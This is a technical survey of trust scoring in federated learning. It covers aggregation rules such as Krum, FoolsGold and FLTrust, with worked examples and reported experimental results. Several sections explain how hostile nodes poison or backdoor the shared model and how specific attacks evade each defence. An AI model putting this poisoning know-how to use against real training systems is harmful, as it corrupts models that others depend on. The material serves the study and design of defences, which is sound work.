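# Trust scoring of participants and their updates in federated learning

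## Federated learning and what a trust score measures

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, such as phones, hospitals or banks, without collecting the data in one place. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a proposed change to a central computer, which combines the proposals. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and wanted models that could learn from the photos and typed text on people's phones without uploading either. According to *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), Google has since used the method to predict the next word on its Gboard keyboard, the Chinese bank WeBank has used it to predict credit risk, and more than ten drug companies have used it to search for new medicines.

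A participant that trains on its own data is called a node (papers also use client, worker or peer). The central computer is the server, and the change that a node proposes is its update. The server never receives the data behind an update, which makes the method attractive but also makes good updates hard to distinguish from bad ones. Trust scoring is one family of methods for addressing this problem. The server assigns a number to each update or node and uses it to decide how much to rely on that update or node.

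### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. At the start of a round the server picks some nodes and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers (the parameters, $w$). Each chosen node $i$ trains on its own dataset $D_i$ by stochastic gradient descent: it takes a small batch of examples, works out which small change to the parameters would reduce the error on that batch, makes the change, and repeats. It ends up with parameters $w_i$ of its own and sends the server the difference, $g_i = w_i - w$. The server then applies an aggregation rule, a formula that turns all the updates into a single update $g$, and moves the model:

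$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha g$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The next round starts from the new $w$.

The standard aggregation rule is federated averaging, which weights each node by how much data it has:

$$g = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|D_i|}{N}\, g_i$$

Here $|D_i|$ is the number of training examples at node $i$ and $N$ is the total over all $n$ nodes, so a node with 600 examples counts twice as much as a node with 300. Since the data never leave the node, in practice the node itself reports $|D_i|$.

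*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes "cross-silo" training, in which perhaps 2 to 100 organisations take part in every round, from "cross-device" training on phones and similar devices. A typical cross-device job draws on a population of a million devices or more, picks 50 to 5,000 of them per round, and runs for 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. At least 5% of the devices in a round typically drop out. Most devices take part once, if at all, and the server generally has no lasting identifier for them, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on a record of each node's past behaviour.

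Updates differ even when every node works correctly, because nodes hold different data. One person's phone holds that person's photos, and McMahan and colleagues treated it as a defining feature of federated learning that no single user's data would represent the population. Such data is called heterogeneous or non-IID (IID stands for "independent and identically distributed"). *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) defines heterogeneity as a difference between nodes in the inputs they see, the mix of labels, how labels depend on inputs, or the amount of data. Experimenters commonly simulate it by distributing labels unevenly across nodes, using a parameter (confusingly, also written $\alpha$) that controls the skew, with smaller values giving more uneven shares. Heterogeneity makes training harder, and it is a bigger problem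 for trust scoring. Dang and colleagues point out that many defences assume honest updates cluster together, but under strong heterogeneity an honest update may already be an outlier.

### How one node can move the average anywhere

Take a model with two parameters and four nodes with equal amounts of data. Three honest nodes send

$$(1.1,\ 1.9), \quad (0.8,\ 2.2), \quad (1.2,\ 2.0)$$

so the model ought to move by roughly $(1, 2)$. An attacker who controls the fourth node would like it to move by $(-5, -10)$ instead. The four updates must then add up to $(-20, -40)$. The honest three add up to $(3.1, 6.1)$, so the attacker sends $(-23.1, -46.1)$ and gets exactly the average it wanted. It need not even see the other updates. If it merely guesses that each honest node will send about $(1, 2)$, it sends $(-23, -46)$ and the average comes out at $(-4.975, -9.975)$.

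Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general version in one line. Suppose the server computes $g = \sum_i \lambda_i g_i$ with any non-zero weights $\lambda_i$ that it fixes in advance, and the attacker at node $n$ wants the result to be some vector $U$. The attacker sends

$$g_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i g_i\Big)$$

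and substituting this into the sum gives $g = U$. More honest nodes don't help; the attacker just sends a bigger vector. Different fixed weights don't help either.

A limit on length would block the hostile vector in the example, which is more than twenty times as long as any of the others. But the attacker can still cut the round's progress in half by sending $(-1, -2)$, which has an ordinary length. If two of the four nodes do this, the model barely moves.

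Blanchard and colleagues note that the server could cancel the attack by setting $\lambda_n$ to zero if it could detect the bad node. A trust score has to provide that detection, so the weights have to depend on the updates the server receives.

### Poisoning and honest faults

Poisoning means corrupting the global model through a node's data or its updates. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training examples, for instance by flipping their labels, and lets the node train on them normally. In update poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly and can choose any values. Any poisoned dataset produces some update, so a defence that works against arbitrary updates also works against poisoned data. Avent and colleagues conjecture that the reverse is not true and that update poisoning is strictly the stronger attack, but they knew of no formal proof.

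Attacks differ in aim as well as route. An untargeted attack reduces the model's overall accuracy, as in the worked example. A targeted attack, or backdoor, plants one specific error and leaves the model's other behavior alone. Avent and colleagues describe an image classifier that learns to label green cars as birds. The error may occur when a small visual mark appears in the picture or, in a worse variant, whenever the car is green. Since averaging dilutes the planted error, attackers often multiply the poisoned update by a large factor before sending it.

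Untargeted attacks are easier to notice than backdoors because the model visibly gets worse at its main task. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) explains that a defender usually does not know what error to look for with a backdoor. In one experiment that Avent and colleagues describe, an attacker with 10% of the participating devices planted a backdoor even though the server was running anomaly detectors, and the poisoned updates looked much like ordinary ones. Some attacks, such as one on all but a small subset of users, are hard to classify as either targeted or untargeted.

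Many bad updates involve no attacker. A device may stall or lose its connection halfway through. A bug in the code that prepares the data may invert the pixels of every image, and the server cannot check for this directly because it never sees the images. A cheap camera may produce poor pictures, or a user may mislabel an example by tapping the wrong button. Avent and colleagues expect such failures to be less damaging than attacks but potentially more common.

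Computer scientists call a node Byzantine if it may send anything, whether through fault or malice, and possibly in collusion with others. The term is convenient because it covers both causes, which the server often can't distinguish and doesn't need to within a single round.

### The usual threat model

Most work on trust scoring shares assumptions about the attacker, which Cao and colleagues state clearly. The attacker controls some of the nodes, either fake ones it registered (Sybils, if one party runs several) or genuine ones it took over. These nodes can send arbitrary updates in every round. In the weaker version, the attacker knows only its own nodes' data and updates, the loss function (the formula for the model's error) and the learning rate. In the stronger version, it also knows every honest node's data and update and the aggregation rule. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the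 attacker has full knowledge and that its nodes can collude freely, which is the safer assumption when designing a defence.

McMahan and colleagues conceded that some trust in the server was still necessary, and later work largely assumes that it is honest. This is reasonable because an attacker who controls the server can rewrite the model directly, without having to submit updates that pass a trust score. A common intermediate assumption is the "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the procedure but may try to reconstruct private data from the updates it receives. *FLARE* (2025), a reputation scheme, makes this assumption and has nodes add random noise to their updates before sending them. Other systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. Hiding updates from the server makes them harder to score, since the simplest way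 to judge an update is to look at it.

### What the score is attached to

A trust score is a number that the server computes from evidence about an update or a node and then uses to decide how much to rely on it. An update score belongs to one update in one round. A node reputation belongs to a node and carries over from round to round. Write $s_i$ for the update score and $r_i$ for the reputation of node $i$ in the current round. Where the server uses them as weights, the aggregation rule becomes

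$$g = \frac{\sum_i a_i\, g_i}{\sum_i a_i}, \qquad a_i = a(s_i, r_i) \ge 0$$

with some function $a$ that the designer chooses. (Many schemes also rescale the updates or multiply by the amount of data.) The score in *FLTrust* is a pure update score. Gholami, Torkzaban and Baras (2021), in *On the Importance of Trust in Next-Generation Networked CPS Systems*, weight nodes by a reputation, and *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) computes a per-round signal first and feeds it into a reputation.

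Because the weights are divided by $\sum_i a_i$, halving all of them changes nothing. A score used this way measures how much the server relies on a node relative to the other nodes in the round. If all the updates in a round are equally bad, the server still applies them at full strength unless it also has a minimum standard. The score is generally not a probability, so 0.8 under one formula has no particular relation to 0.8 under another. Some authors also use "trust score" to mean something else. *FederatedTrust* (2023), for example, computes a trust score for a whole federated model by combining ratings of its various qualities.

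Gholami and colleagues denote the message a node sends separately from the update it computes, because a hostile node, unlike an honest one, sends something other than what it computed. A third party may also alter the message on its way to the server. The server sees only the version it receives. If it scores that version badly and lowers the node's reputation, it may be penalising the node for bad training, for deliberate substitution, or for somebody else's tampering.

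The distinction between trusting a source and trusting what it sends is older than federated learning. In *On Data-Centric Trust Establishment in Ephemeral Ad Hoc Networks*, Raya, Papadimitratos and colleagues studied cars that warn each other about ice and traffic jams. A police car may deserve more trust than a private one in general, but a fresh report from a private car close to the ice can be better evidence than an old report from a police car far away. They therefore scored each report, with trust in the sender as only one input. In *Provenance-based trustworthiness assessment in sensor networks*, scores for data and scores for the nodes that handled them affect each other. The same distinction applies in federated learning, because a node with an excellent record can send a ruinous update if its software breaks, and a new node can send a good one.

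### Trust, trustworthiness and authentication

In this setting, trust is the server's estimate of trustworthiness, which is whether a node trained properly on sound data or whether an update would improve the model. The estimate can be wrong whenever the formula measures something that is only correlated with trustworthiness. For instance, *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* states that its score measures agreement with a consensus, not performance. An honest node with rare data may therefore score low because its updates differ from everyone else's.

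*Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) scored nodes by their contribution to the model's performance and on three measures of trustworthiness. With a few exceptions, the correlations between the performance score and the other scores were below 0.1 in absolute value. The trustworthiness measures are themselves estimates, so the result doesn't show how well any score matches the truth. But it suggests that a node's contribution to performance is a poor guide to the other qualities one might want from it.

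Authentication establishes who sent a message and, with a digital signature, that nobody changed it on the way. It does not show whether the sender's data is good, so a phone with a valid key and a broken camera passes every such check. Ma, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Trusted AI in Multi-agent Systems*, add that cryptography does not solve the problem of completely new participants, and they point to reputation models for unknown nodes. Reputation still depends on authentication, because a record is of little use if a participant can drop it and return under a new name.

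### The parts of a scoring scheme

Every scheme needs a source of evidence, a formula that turns the evidence into a number, a memory of earlier rounds, and a decision. The memory may be empty, as in *FLTrust*, which starts afresh each round. More often it is a running average that gives older rounds less and less weight. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026), in which nodes rate their peers, keeps a separate record for each kind of task, so the same node can score 0.85 for vision and 0.42 for language. The decision may be a yes or no, or a weight. *Secure-CHG* (2026) starts from a node's contribution in the current round, adds a bonus or penalty depending on whether its long-term reputation is above or below the average, and sets any negative result to zero.

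Formulas are easy to vary, and the literature varies them endlessly. The choice of evidence goes deeper, because each source is only as good as some assumption about the world:

- The other updates in the same round cost nothing extra to use. They help only if the honest ones are numerous enough and similar enough to stand out as a group.
- The server can hold data of its own, usually a small clean set known as a root dataset. Cao and colleagues got by with fewer than 100 examples, and they mention that Google had employees type on Gboard to produce such a set. It has to resemble what the nodes hold.
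- A node's record is informative if past conduct predicts future conduct, which an attacker can arrange to be true until the moment it matters.
- Identity checks and secure hardware can show where an update came from. Avent and colleagues imagine a phone that certifies that an update came from pictures its own camera took, though the pictures could still be of anything.
- Other parties can report what they have seen of a node. Gholami and colleagues have each node give more weight to the neighbours it already trusts, so a mistake about a neighbour also becomes a mistake about everyone that neighbour describes.

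## Scoring an update by comparing it with the others

Most schemes that compare an update with the others in its round treat it as suspect if it is far from them. A few instead treat updates as suspect if they are too similar to each other.

### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues followed their proof that fixed weights fail with a rule called Krum, which picks one update per round and discards the rest. The obvious way to pick is to take the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two colluding attackers can beat that. Suppose four honest nodes send

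$$A=(1.1, 1.9),\quad B=(0.8, 2.2),\quad C=(1.2, 2.0),\quad D=(0.9, 1.8)$$

and one attacker sends $(-29, -57.9)$. This drags the average of the round far away, and a second attacker then sends $(-5, -10)$, which is exactly the average of all six. The average always has the smallest total squared distance, so the second attacker wins.

Krum avoids this by ignoring remote updates. With $n$ nodes of which at most $f$ are Byzantine, the server computes for each update

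$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to $g_i$. The lowest score wins (so here, unlike in most trust scores, low is good). In the six-node example each update has two neighbours, and the attacker's $(-5,-10)$ scores about 353 while $A$ scores 0.07.

Now take the same four honest nodes and a single attacker $E$ who sends $(-2, 1)$, a vector of ordinary length. With $n=5$ and $f=1$, each score again adds up two squared distances:

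| Node | Update | Two nearest (squared distance) | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.1, 1.9) | C (0.02), D (0.05) | 0.07 |
| B | (0.8, 2.2) | D (0.17), A (0.18) | 0.35 |
| C | (1.2, 2.0) | A (0.02), D (0.13) | 0.15 |
| D | (0.9, 1.8) | A (0.05), C (0.13) | 0.18 |
| E | (−2, 1) | D (9.05), B (9.28) | 18.33 |

The server applies $A$. The plain average would have been $(0.4, 1.78)$.

The proof depends on the number of neighbours. The score of each honest update leaves out the $f+1$ updates furthest from it. At least one of those must be honest, so the neighbours that are counted, even hostile ones, are no further away than that honest update. A hostile update can be selected only if it scores at least as well as every honest one, which limits how far it can stray.

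The guarantee requires $2f+2<n$, honest updates that are independent draws from one distribution, and limited noise. If $\sigma_{tot}$ is the typical distance of an honest update from the true gradient (the direction and size of the step computed from the full data), then $\eta(n,f)\,\sigma_{tot}$ must be smaller than the length of that gradient. For 100 nodes with 20 hostile, $\eta$ is about 36, so the proof applies only while honest updates typically deviate by less than a thirty-sixth of the gradient's length. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it gets harder to meet as training proceeds because the gradient shrinks while the noise may not.

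Krum also discards every update but one. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates instead, and practitioners tend to prefer it. Blanchard and colleagues gave a proof for a version that reruns Krum after each pick, but left open whether the server could safely score the updates once and take the $m$ with the lowest scores. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave what they describe as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. Their bounds for Multi-Krum are never worse than those for Krum, which they also tightened.

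### Median and trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean do not score nodes. For each parameter, the server either takes the middle of the values that the nodes propose or drops the $\beta$ largest and $\beta$ smallest and averages the rest. In the example above, the median is $(0.9, 1.9)$, which no node sent, and the trimmed mean with $\beta=1$ is $(0.93, 1.9)$. A node's value may be used for one parameter and dropped for the next, so these methods give little information about which nodes to trust.

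Taking the median of each parameter separately has an advantage over Krum when faults are scattered. Suppose five nodes each send values for five parameters, and each node corrupts a different parameter. All five updates are now bad, so Krum can only pick a bad one. But every parameter still has four good values, so the median works. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proves that a rule that outputs one of the updates it received cannot withstand corruption spread across coordinates in this way.

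### FoolsGold and the opposite sign

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) bases its defence, FoolsGold, on the observation that Sybils share a goal. Sybils that all push for the same error should send similar updates, while honest updates should differ because the participants' data differ. FoolsGold therefore gives less weight to nodes whose updates are similar.

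The server adds up each node's updates so far and computes the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ between the totals for nodes $i$ and $j$ (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles). It uses angle rather than distance because an attacker can change the length of an update freely but cannot change its direction without weakening the attack. The remaining steps are:

1. Let $v_i$ be node $i$'s highest similarity to any other node. Where $v_j > v_i$, multiply $c_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$. This "pardoning" protects an honest node that merely happens to resemble a Sybil.
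2. Set the weight to $\alpha_i = 1 - \max_j c_{ij}$ and rescale so that the largest weight is 1.
3. Replace $\alpha_i$ by $\kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right)$, cut off at 0 and 1, where $\kappa$ is a constant. This pushes weights towards the two ends, so that a crowd of Sybils with tiny weights cannot add up to a large one.

In most of their experiments Fung and colleagues switched the history off and compared only the current round's updates.

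Krum and FoolsGold can score the same nodes in opposite ways. In an example with seven nodes and a six-parameter model, five honest nodes each hold a different class of data, and each raises a different parameter by 3. Two Sybils both raise the sixth parameter by 3. The squared distance between any two updates is 18, except that the Sybils' updates are identical. With $f=2$, each Krum score is the sum of the squared distances to an update's three nearest neighbours. The honest nodes score $18+18+18=54$ and the Sybils $0+18+18=36$. Krum picks the lowest score, so it applies a Sybil's update, and Multi-Krum removes two honest nodes. In FoolsGold, the similarity is 1 between the Sybils and 0 between every other pair, so the Sybils get no weight and the honest nodes get full weight.

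On nodes $A$ to $E$ from the table, FoolsGold gives the four honest nodes weight 0 and the attacker, $E$, weight 1 after the third step. The honest updates point in nearly the same direction, with similarities above 0.98, while $E$'s update is almost at right angles to them. The effect is extreme because the example model has only two parameters. In a large model, random sampling of the training batches keeps honest updates further apart. When Fung and colleagues varied how much data honest nodes had in common, from none to complete overlap, the attack success rate of five Sybils always stayed below 1%.

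In experiments, FoolsGold withstood 990 Sybils against 10 honest nodes, whereas Multi-Krum failed once Sybils exceeded about a third of the nodes, even though the server was given their exact number. FoolsGold did worst against a lone attacker, and in one such test it penalised an honest node as if it were colluding. Running both rules together, with Multi-Krum set to remove one node, stopped simultaneous attacks by a lone attacker and five Sybils.

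Sybils can also hide how similar their updates are by having one add random noise to its update and another subtract the same noise, which leaves the sum unchanged. This defeated FoolsGold when the server compared all parameters, but not when the server compared only the most influential tenth of them or fewer.

Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer (2022), in *FL-Defender*, kept the cosine similarities but went back to suspecting the odd one out. Their server compares only the last layer of each update, where a planted error shows most clearly, and compresses each node's list of similarities to two numbers. It then measures how well each node's pair lines up with the median pair and adds the result to a running total $H_i$. The trust score is

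$$\gamma_i = \frac{\max(0,\ H_i - Q_1)}{\max_k (H_k - Q_1)}$$

where $Q_1$ is the first quartile of the totals. Since a quarter of the totals lie below the first quartile, roughly a quarter of the nodes get no weight even if everybody is honest. That fits the authors' assumption that at most 20% of nodes are hostile, but it is a standing cost.

### The honest-majority argument

Krum, the median and FL-Defender all assume that most nodes are honest, that honest updates cluster together, and that hostile updates lie outside the cluster. If all three assumptions hold, an update's distance from the cluster indicates whether it is hostile, but any of them can fail.

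**Most nodes are honest.** Comparison cannot work without some assumption of this kind. If half the nodes send one update and half send another, the server receives the same updates whichever half is hostile. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer defend their 20% limit by noting that Gboard has millions of users, so an attacker would have to compromise a huge number of phones. This argument is persuasive for hijacked phones, but much less so for fake ones if registration is easy.

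An honest majority in the population is also not enough, because the server receives updates from only a sample of nodes in each round. If 20% of a large population is hostile and the server picks 10 nodes at random, about 12% of rounds will contain four or more hostile nodes, which is more than Krum can tolerate with $n=10$. With samples of 100, the chance of exceeding Krum's limit is negligible.

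The honest majority must also exist among the nodes whose data covers the target of the attack. Fung and colleagues trained a digit classifier on ten honest nodes, each holding a single digit, and added Sybils whose 1s were labelled as 7s. One Sybil caused the model to classify 35.9% of 1s as 7s, and two raised this to 96.2%. The honest nodes still outnumbered the Sybils five to one, but only one of them had any 1s. The server used plain averaging, so the experiment doesn't show that Krum fails, but it does show that the number of nodes on each side is a poor guide to their influence over a particular error.

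Krum's proof assumes that honest updates cluster, but heterogeneous data undermines this assumption. Fung and colleagues found that Multi-Krum removed the honest nodes when their updates varied a lot and the Sybils' updates varied little. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with 4 of 20 nodes relabelling dogs as cats. On heterogeneous data, the final model classified 29.6% of dogs as cats under plain averaging, 16.6% under FL-Defender and 51.5% under Multi-Krum, which was therefore considerably worse than no defence.

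FoolsGold needs honest updates to differ, and it also had trouble. With no attackers present, its accuracy on dogs was 52.9%, compared with 66.7% for averaging. Some honest nodes evidently looked alike despite the heterogeneity.

**Hostile updates lie outside the cluster.** This is the weakest premise, because the attacker chooses where its updates lie.

### Attacks that stay close to the honest updates

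*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) presents attacks against all three rules. In each round, the attacker works out whether honest training would raise or lower each parameter, then tries to push it the other way as far as the rule allows.

To attack Krum, one hostile node shifts every parameter of the current model by the same amount $\lambda$ in the wrong direction and submits the result. The other hostile nodes send near-copies of it. With 100 nodes, 20 of them hostile, Krum scores each update by its distances to the 78 nearest other updates. For the hostile update, 19 of those are near-copies at almost no distance. The attacker starts with a large $\lambda$ and keeps halving it until Krum selects the hostile update.

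Against the median and trimmed mean, attackers place their values just past the edge of the honest range, on the wrong side. Going further gains nothing. In the five-node example, the trimmed mean of the first parameter is 0.93 whether the attacker sends $-2$ or $0.79$, since the server drops the value either way. The attack does harm because the server also drops honest values at the other end. With 20 hostile values below 80 honest ones and $\beta=20$, the server removes the 20 hostile values and the 20 highest honest ones, then averages the lowest 60 honest values. The median similarly shifts from the middle of the honest values to about the 30th lowest of the 80.

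If honest values follow a bell curve, the shift is about 0.4 standard deviations for the trimmed mean and 0.3 for the median. This is trivial when honest nodes agree closely, but if they disagree by more than a few times the average step, the attacker can reverse the step in every round.

Fang and colleagues tested this with 20 of 100 nodes hostile, on moderately heterogeneous data, and told the server the exact number of hostile nodes. These are the error rates of the trained neural networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and images of cancer tissue (CH-MNIST):

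| Data and rule | No attack | Random noise | Attacker sees only its own nodes | Attacker sees all nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| MNIST, trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| MNIST, median | 6% | 6% | 28% | 32% |
| CH-MNIST, Krum | 29% | 30% | 73% | 81% |
| CH-MNIST, trimmed mean | 17% | 25% | 69% | 69% |
| CH-MNIST, median | 17% | 20% | 57% | 63% |

Random noise did little damage, so a defence tested only against noise can look excellent. Krum was damaged most, presumably because when it selects a hostile update, that update becomes the whole step. Krum also had the highest error when there was no attack. These results don't contradict the theorems behind the rules because, as Fang and colleagues point out, the theorems' bounds describe how error scales and leave out constant factors, which can be large enough to ruin a model.

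A hostile update can also stay within the spread of the honest ones. In the Min-Max attack, no hostile update is further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other, so no threshold on distance can remove the hostile updates without also putting honest ones at risk. *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, 2025) tested the attack on data about shoppers' purchases, with 20% of nodes hostile. Error rose from 21% to 40% under the trimmed mean and from 23% to 49% under the median.

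### Repairing the comparison

One response is to down-weight distant updates gradually instead of cutting them off. Ebron, Zhang and Yang, in *Identifying the Truth of Global Model*, borrowed a technique for reconciling conflicting reports from sources of unknown reliability. Their method, FedTruth, estimates a consensus update and the weights together:

1. Start with the average of all the updates.
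2. Measure each update's distance from the current estimate and divide by the total of these distances.
3. Give each update a weight that falls as this share rises (for example, one divided by the share), scaled so that the weights add up to 1.
4. Take the weighted average as the new estimate, and repeat until it settles, which takes 5 to 40 passes.

For nodes $A$ to $E$, the estimate starts at $(0.4, 1.78)$ with the attacker's weight at 0.20. The first pass moves the estimate to $(0.80, 1.91)$ and cuts the attacker's weight to 0.06, and the second cuts that weight to 0.02. The method is attractive because an honest outlier would also keep a small weight.

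In tests with 10 nodes per round, 3 attackers who multiplied their updates by ten did not affect FedTruth. With 4 attackers, the model learned more slowly but still reached 80% accuracy on MNIST after 100 rounds. FedTruth took 4.9 seconds to combine 1,000 updates, while Krum, which compares every pair, took about 23 hours in the same tests. Cosine distance was the most effective distance measure against a backdoor, but it could not detect the multiplied updates because it ignores length.

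FedTruth still needs most nodes to be honest. Ebron and colleagues try to prove that it is resilient, but the last step of the proof is invalid because it replaces distances that may involve hostile updates with distances among honest ones.

Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues argue that the old rules are good enough if the server first makes the updates more uniform. Their method, FoundationFL, adds synthetic updates of the server's own making. For each parameter the server notes the largest and the smallest value received, which gives two extreme vectors, $g_{max}$ and $g_{min}$. Each update then gets the score

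$$s_i = \min\big(\lVert g_i - g_{max}\rVert,\ \lVert g_i - g_{min}\rVert\big)$$

and the server picks the update with the highest score, the one furthest from both extremes. (One sentence in the paper describes a high score as a sign of malice, but the formula and the pseudocode both select the highest.) It adds copies of that update, normally half as many as there are nodes, and applies the median or trimmed mean to the enlarged set. On nodes $A$ to $E$ the scores are 0.32, 0.40, 0.20, 0.50 and 0, so the server copies $D$.

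The reported results are strong. With 20 of 100 nodes hostile, the attack that Fang, Cao and colleagues designed for the trimmed mean produced these error rates:

| Data | Trimmed mean | FoundationFL with trimmed mean | Median | FoundationFL with median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27% | 5% | 23% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79% | 25% | 84% | 24% |

On the purchase data, error under the Min-Max attack fell from 40% to 21% with the trimmed mean. With 45% of the MNIST nodes hostile, error was at most 12% under every attack tested. At 50%, the method failed, and the attack designed for Krum raised error to 64% with the trimmed mean and 27% with the median.

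The convergence theorems, however, assume that the server makes its synthetic updates from its own clean data, and the method uses no such data. The selected update can apparently be hostile, since the Krum attack drove error to 91% when the server applied that update alone, without the median or trimmed mean. If the server selects a hostile update when 20 of 100 nodes are hostile, the 50 copies of it raise the hostile total to 70 out of 150, just short of a majority.

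The threat model also assumes that the server is secure, so the attacker cannot see the synthetic updates. But in this model the attacker knows every node's update and the aggregation rule. Because the selection involves no randomness, an attacker who knows the method could compute the synthetic updates. The paper's two adaptive attacks come from earlier work and do not target the selection step.

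## Scoring an update by its direction against a trusted update

Rules that compare updates only with one another break down when hostile nodes send most of the updates, and careful attackers can mislead them with far fewer. FLTrust, the method of Cao and colleagues, compares each update with one that the server made itself. The server collects a small clean dataset, the root dataset, and trains on it in every round exactly as a node would. This gives it a reference update, $g_0$. Updates that point in roughly the same direction as $g_0$ get high scores, and updates that point away from it get zero. (A server with its own data could instead measure whether an update reduces the model's error, but that is a different kind of score.)

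### How FLTrust works

At the start of a round the server sends out the model as usual. While the nodes train, the server runs the same procedure on the root dataset $D_0$, with the same number of steps, batch size and learning rate, and obtains $g_0$. It then scores each incoming update by its cosine similarity with $g_0$, replacing negative values with zero:

$$s_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\langle g_i, g_0\rangle}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert}\right)$$

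Next it stretches or shrinks every update to the length of $g_0$, and takes the average weighted by the scores:

$$\bar g_i = \frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i, \qquad g = \frac{\sum_i s_i\,\bar g_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

The reference update itself is not part of the average. Suppose $g_0 = (3,4)$, which has length 5, and four nodes send updates:

| Update | Cosine with $g_0$ | Score | Rescaled update | Share of the weight |
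|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 1 | 1 | (3, 4) | 42% |
| (5, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 | (5, 0) | 25% |
| (−30, −40) | −1 | 0 | (−3, −4) | 0% |
| (0, 50) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0, 5) | 33% |

The aggregate is $(2.5, 3.33)$. The plain mean would have been $(-4.75, 4.5)$, which moves the first parameter the wrong way.

The last update still gets a third of the weight, even though it is ten times as long as $g_0$ and points about 37 degrees away from it. Its score would be the same whether it came from an attacker or from an honest node with unusual data. FLTrust excludes an update only if it is at least 90 degrees from $g_0$, and gives every closer update some weight.

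Without rescaling, the last update would swamp the others and the aggregate would be $(3.75, 20)$. Clipping negative scores keeps the denominator, which is the sum of the scores, from going negative. Without clipping, an update that points directly away from $g_0$ would get a weight of $-1$, which would reverse it to point forward in the numerator but subtract 1 from the denominator. If three nodes sent $(-30,-40)$ instead of one, the unclipped scores would add up to $-0.6$ and the aggregate would be $(-25, -33.3)$. The server would then move the model backwards by more than eight times the length of $g_0$.

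The formula also doesn't use the amount of data each node has. In federated averaging, a node can gain influence by overstating its number of examples, which the server can't check. FLTrust prevents this. The drawback is that an honest node with 10,000 examples counts no more than one with 100 if their updates point the same way.

### The original experiments

Cao and colleagues used six datasets: two versions of MNIST that differed in how the digits were spread across nodes, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10, CH-MNIST (images of cancer tissue), and motion-sensor readings from the smartphones of 30 people, each of whom served as one node. CH-MNIST had 40 nodes, while both MNIST versions, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 had 100 each. By default, 20% of the nodes were hostile, and the root dataset had 100 examples drawn from the same pool as the nodes' data. Every node made one training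 step in every round.

The experiments tested FLTrust against label flipping, the attacks that Fang, Cao and colleagues had designed for Krum and the trimmed mean, and a backdoor attack that multiplies its updates by the number of nodes. They also included an adaptive attack designed for FLTrust, in which the attacker knows $g_0$, the formula and everyone's updates. The attacker starts from the updates that the trimmed-mean attack would send, tests random changes to each one, and moves in the direction that pushes the aggregate furthest from where it would go without the attack.

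These are the error rates on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 90%:

| Attack | Averaging | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 54% | 24% | 25% | 18% |
| Flipped labels | 21% | 56% | 27% | 45% | 18% |
| Krum attack | 24% | 90% | 52% | 64% | 18% |
| Trimmed-mean attack | 81% | 51% | 72% | 75% | 20% |
| Adaptive attack on FLTrust | 90% | 58% | 69% | 82% | 20% |

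The backdoor succeeded on 96% of its targets under the trimmed mean and the median, on 7% under Krum and on 2% under FLTrust. The other datasets gave similar results. FLTrust's error under the untargeted attacks was at most 4 percentage points higher than that of plain averaging without attackers.

The comparison is somewhat uneven, since FLTrust had 100 clean examples and the other rules had none. (On the other hand, Krum and the trimmed mean knew the exact number of hostile nodes, which FLTrust doesn't need.) But the root examples alone could not have produced these models. On heterogeneous MNIST, a server that trained only on its own 100 examples reached 21% error, against 5% for FLTrust. Cao and colleagues ran other variants on the same data:

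| Variant | No attack | Trimmed-mean attack | Multiplied backdoor | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Without clipping | 28% | 90% | 94% | 90% |
| Without rescaling | 5% | 8% | 94% | 6% |
| Shrinking long updates but not stretching short ones | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Adding $g_0$ to the average with a score of 1 | 7% | 10% | 8% | 94% |

Clipping was essential even without an attacker. Rescaling mattered mainly against the multiplied backdoor, and nearly all of its benefit came from shrinking long updates. Stretching short updates changed the results by at most one point, although Cao and colleagues had argued that it would also help because short updates more often come from honest nodes. They attribute the losses from including $g_0$ to the small size of the root dataset, which dilutes the honest nodes' contributions. That fits the small losses in most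 columns but doesn't obviously explain a jump from 6% to 94% under the adaptive attack.

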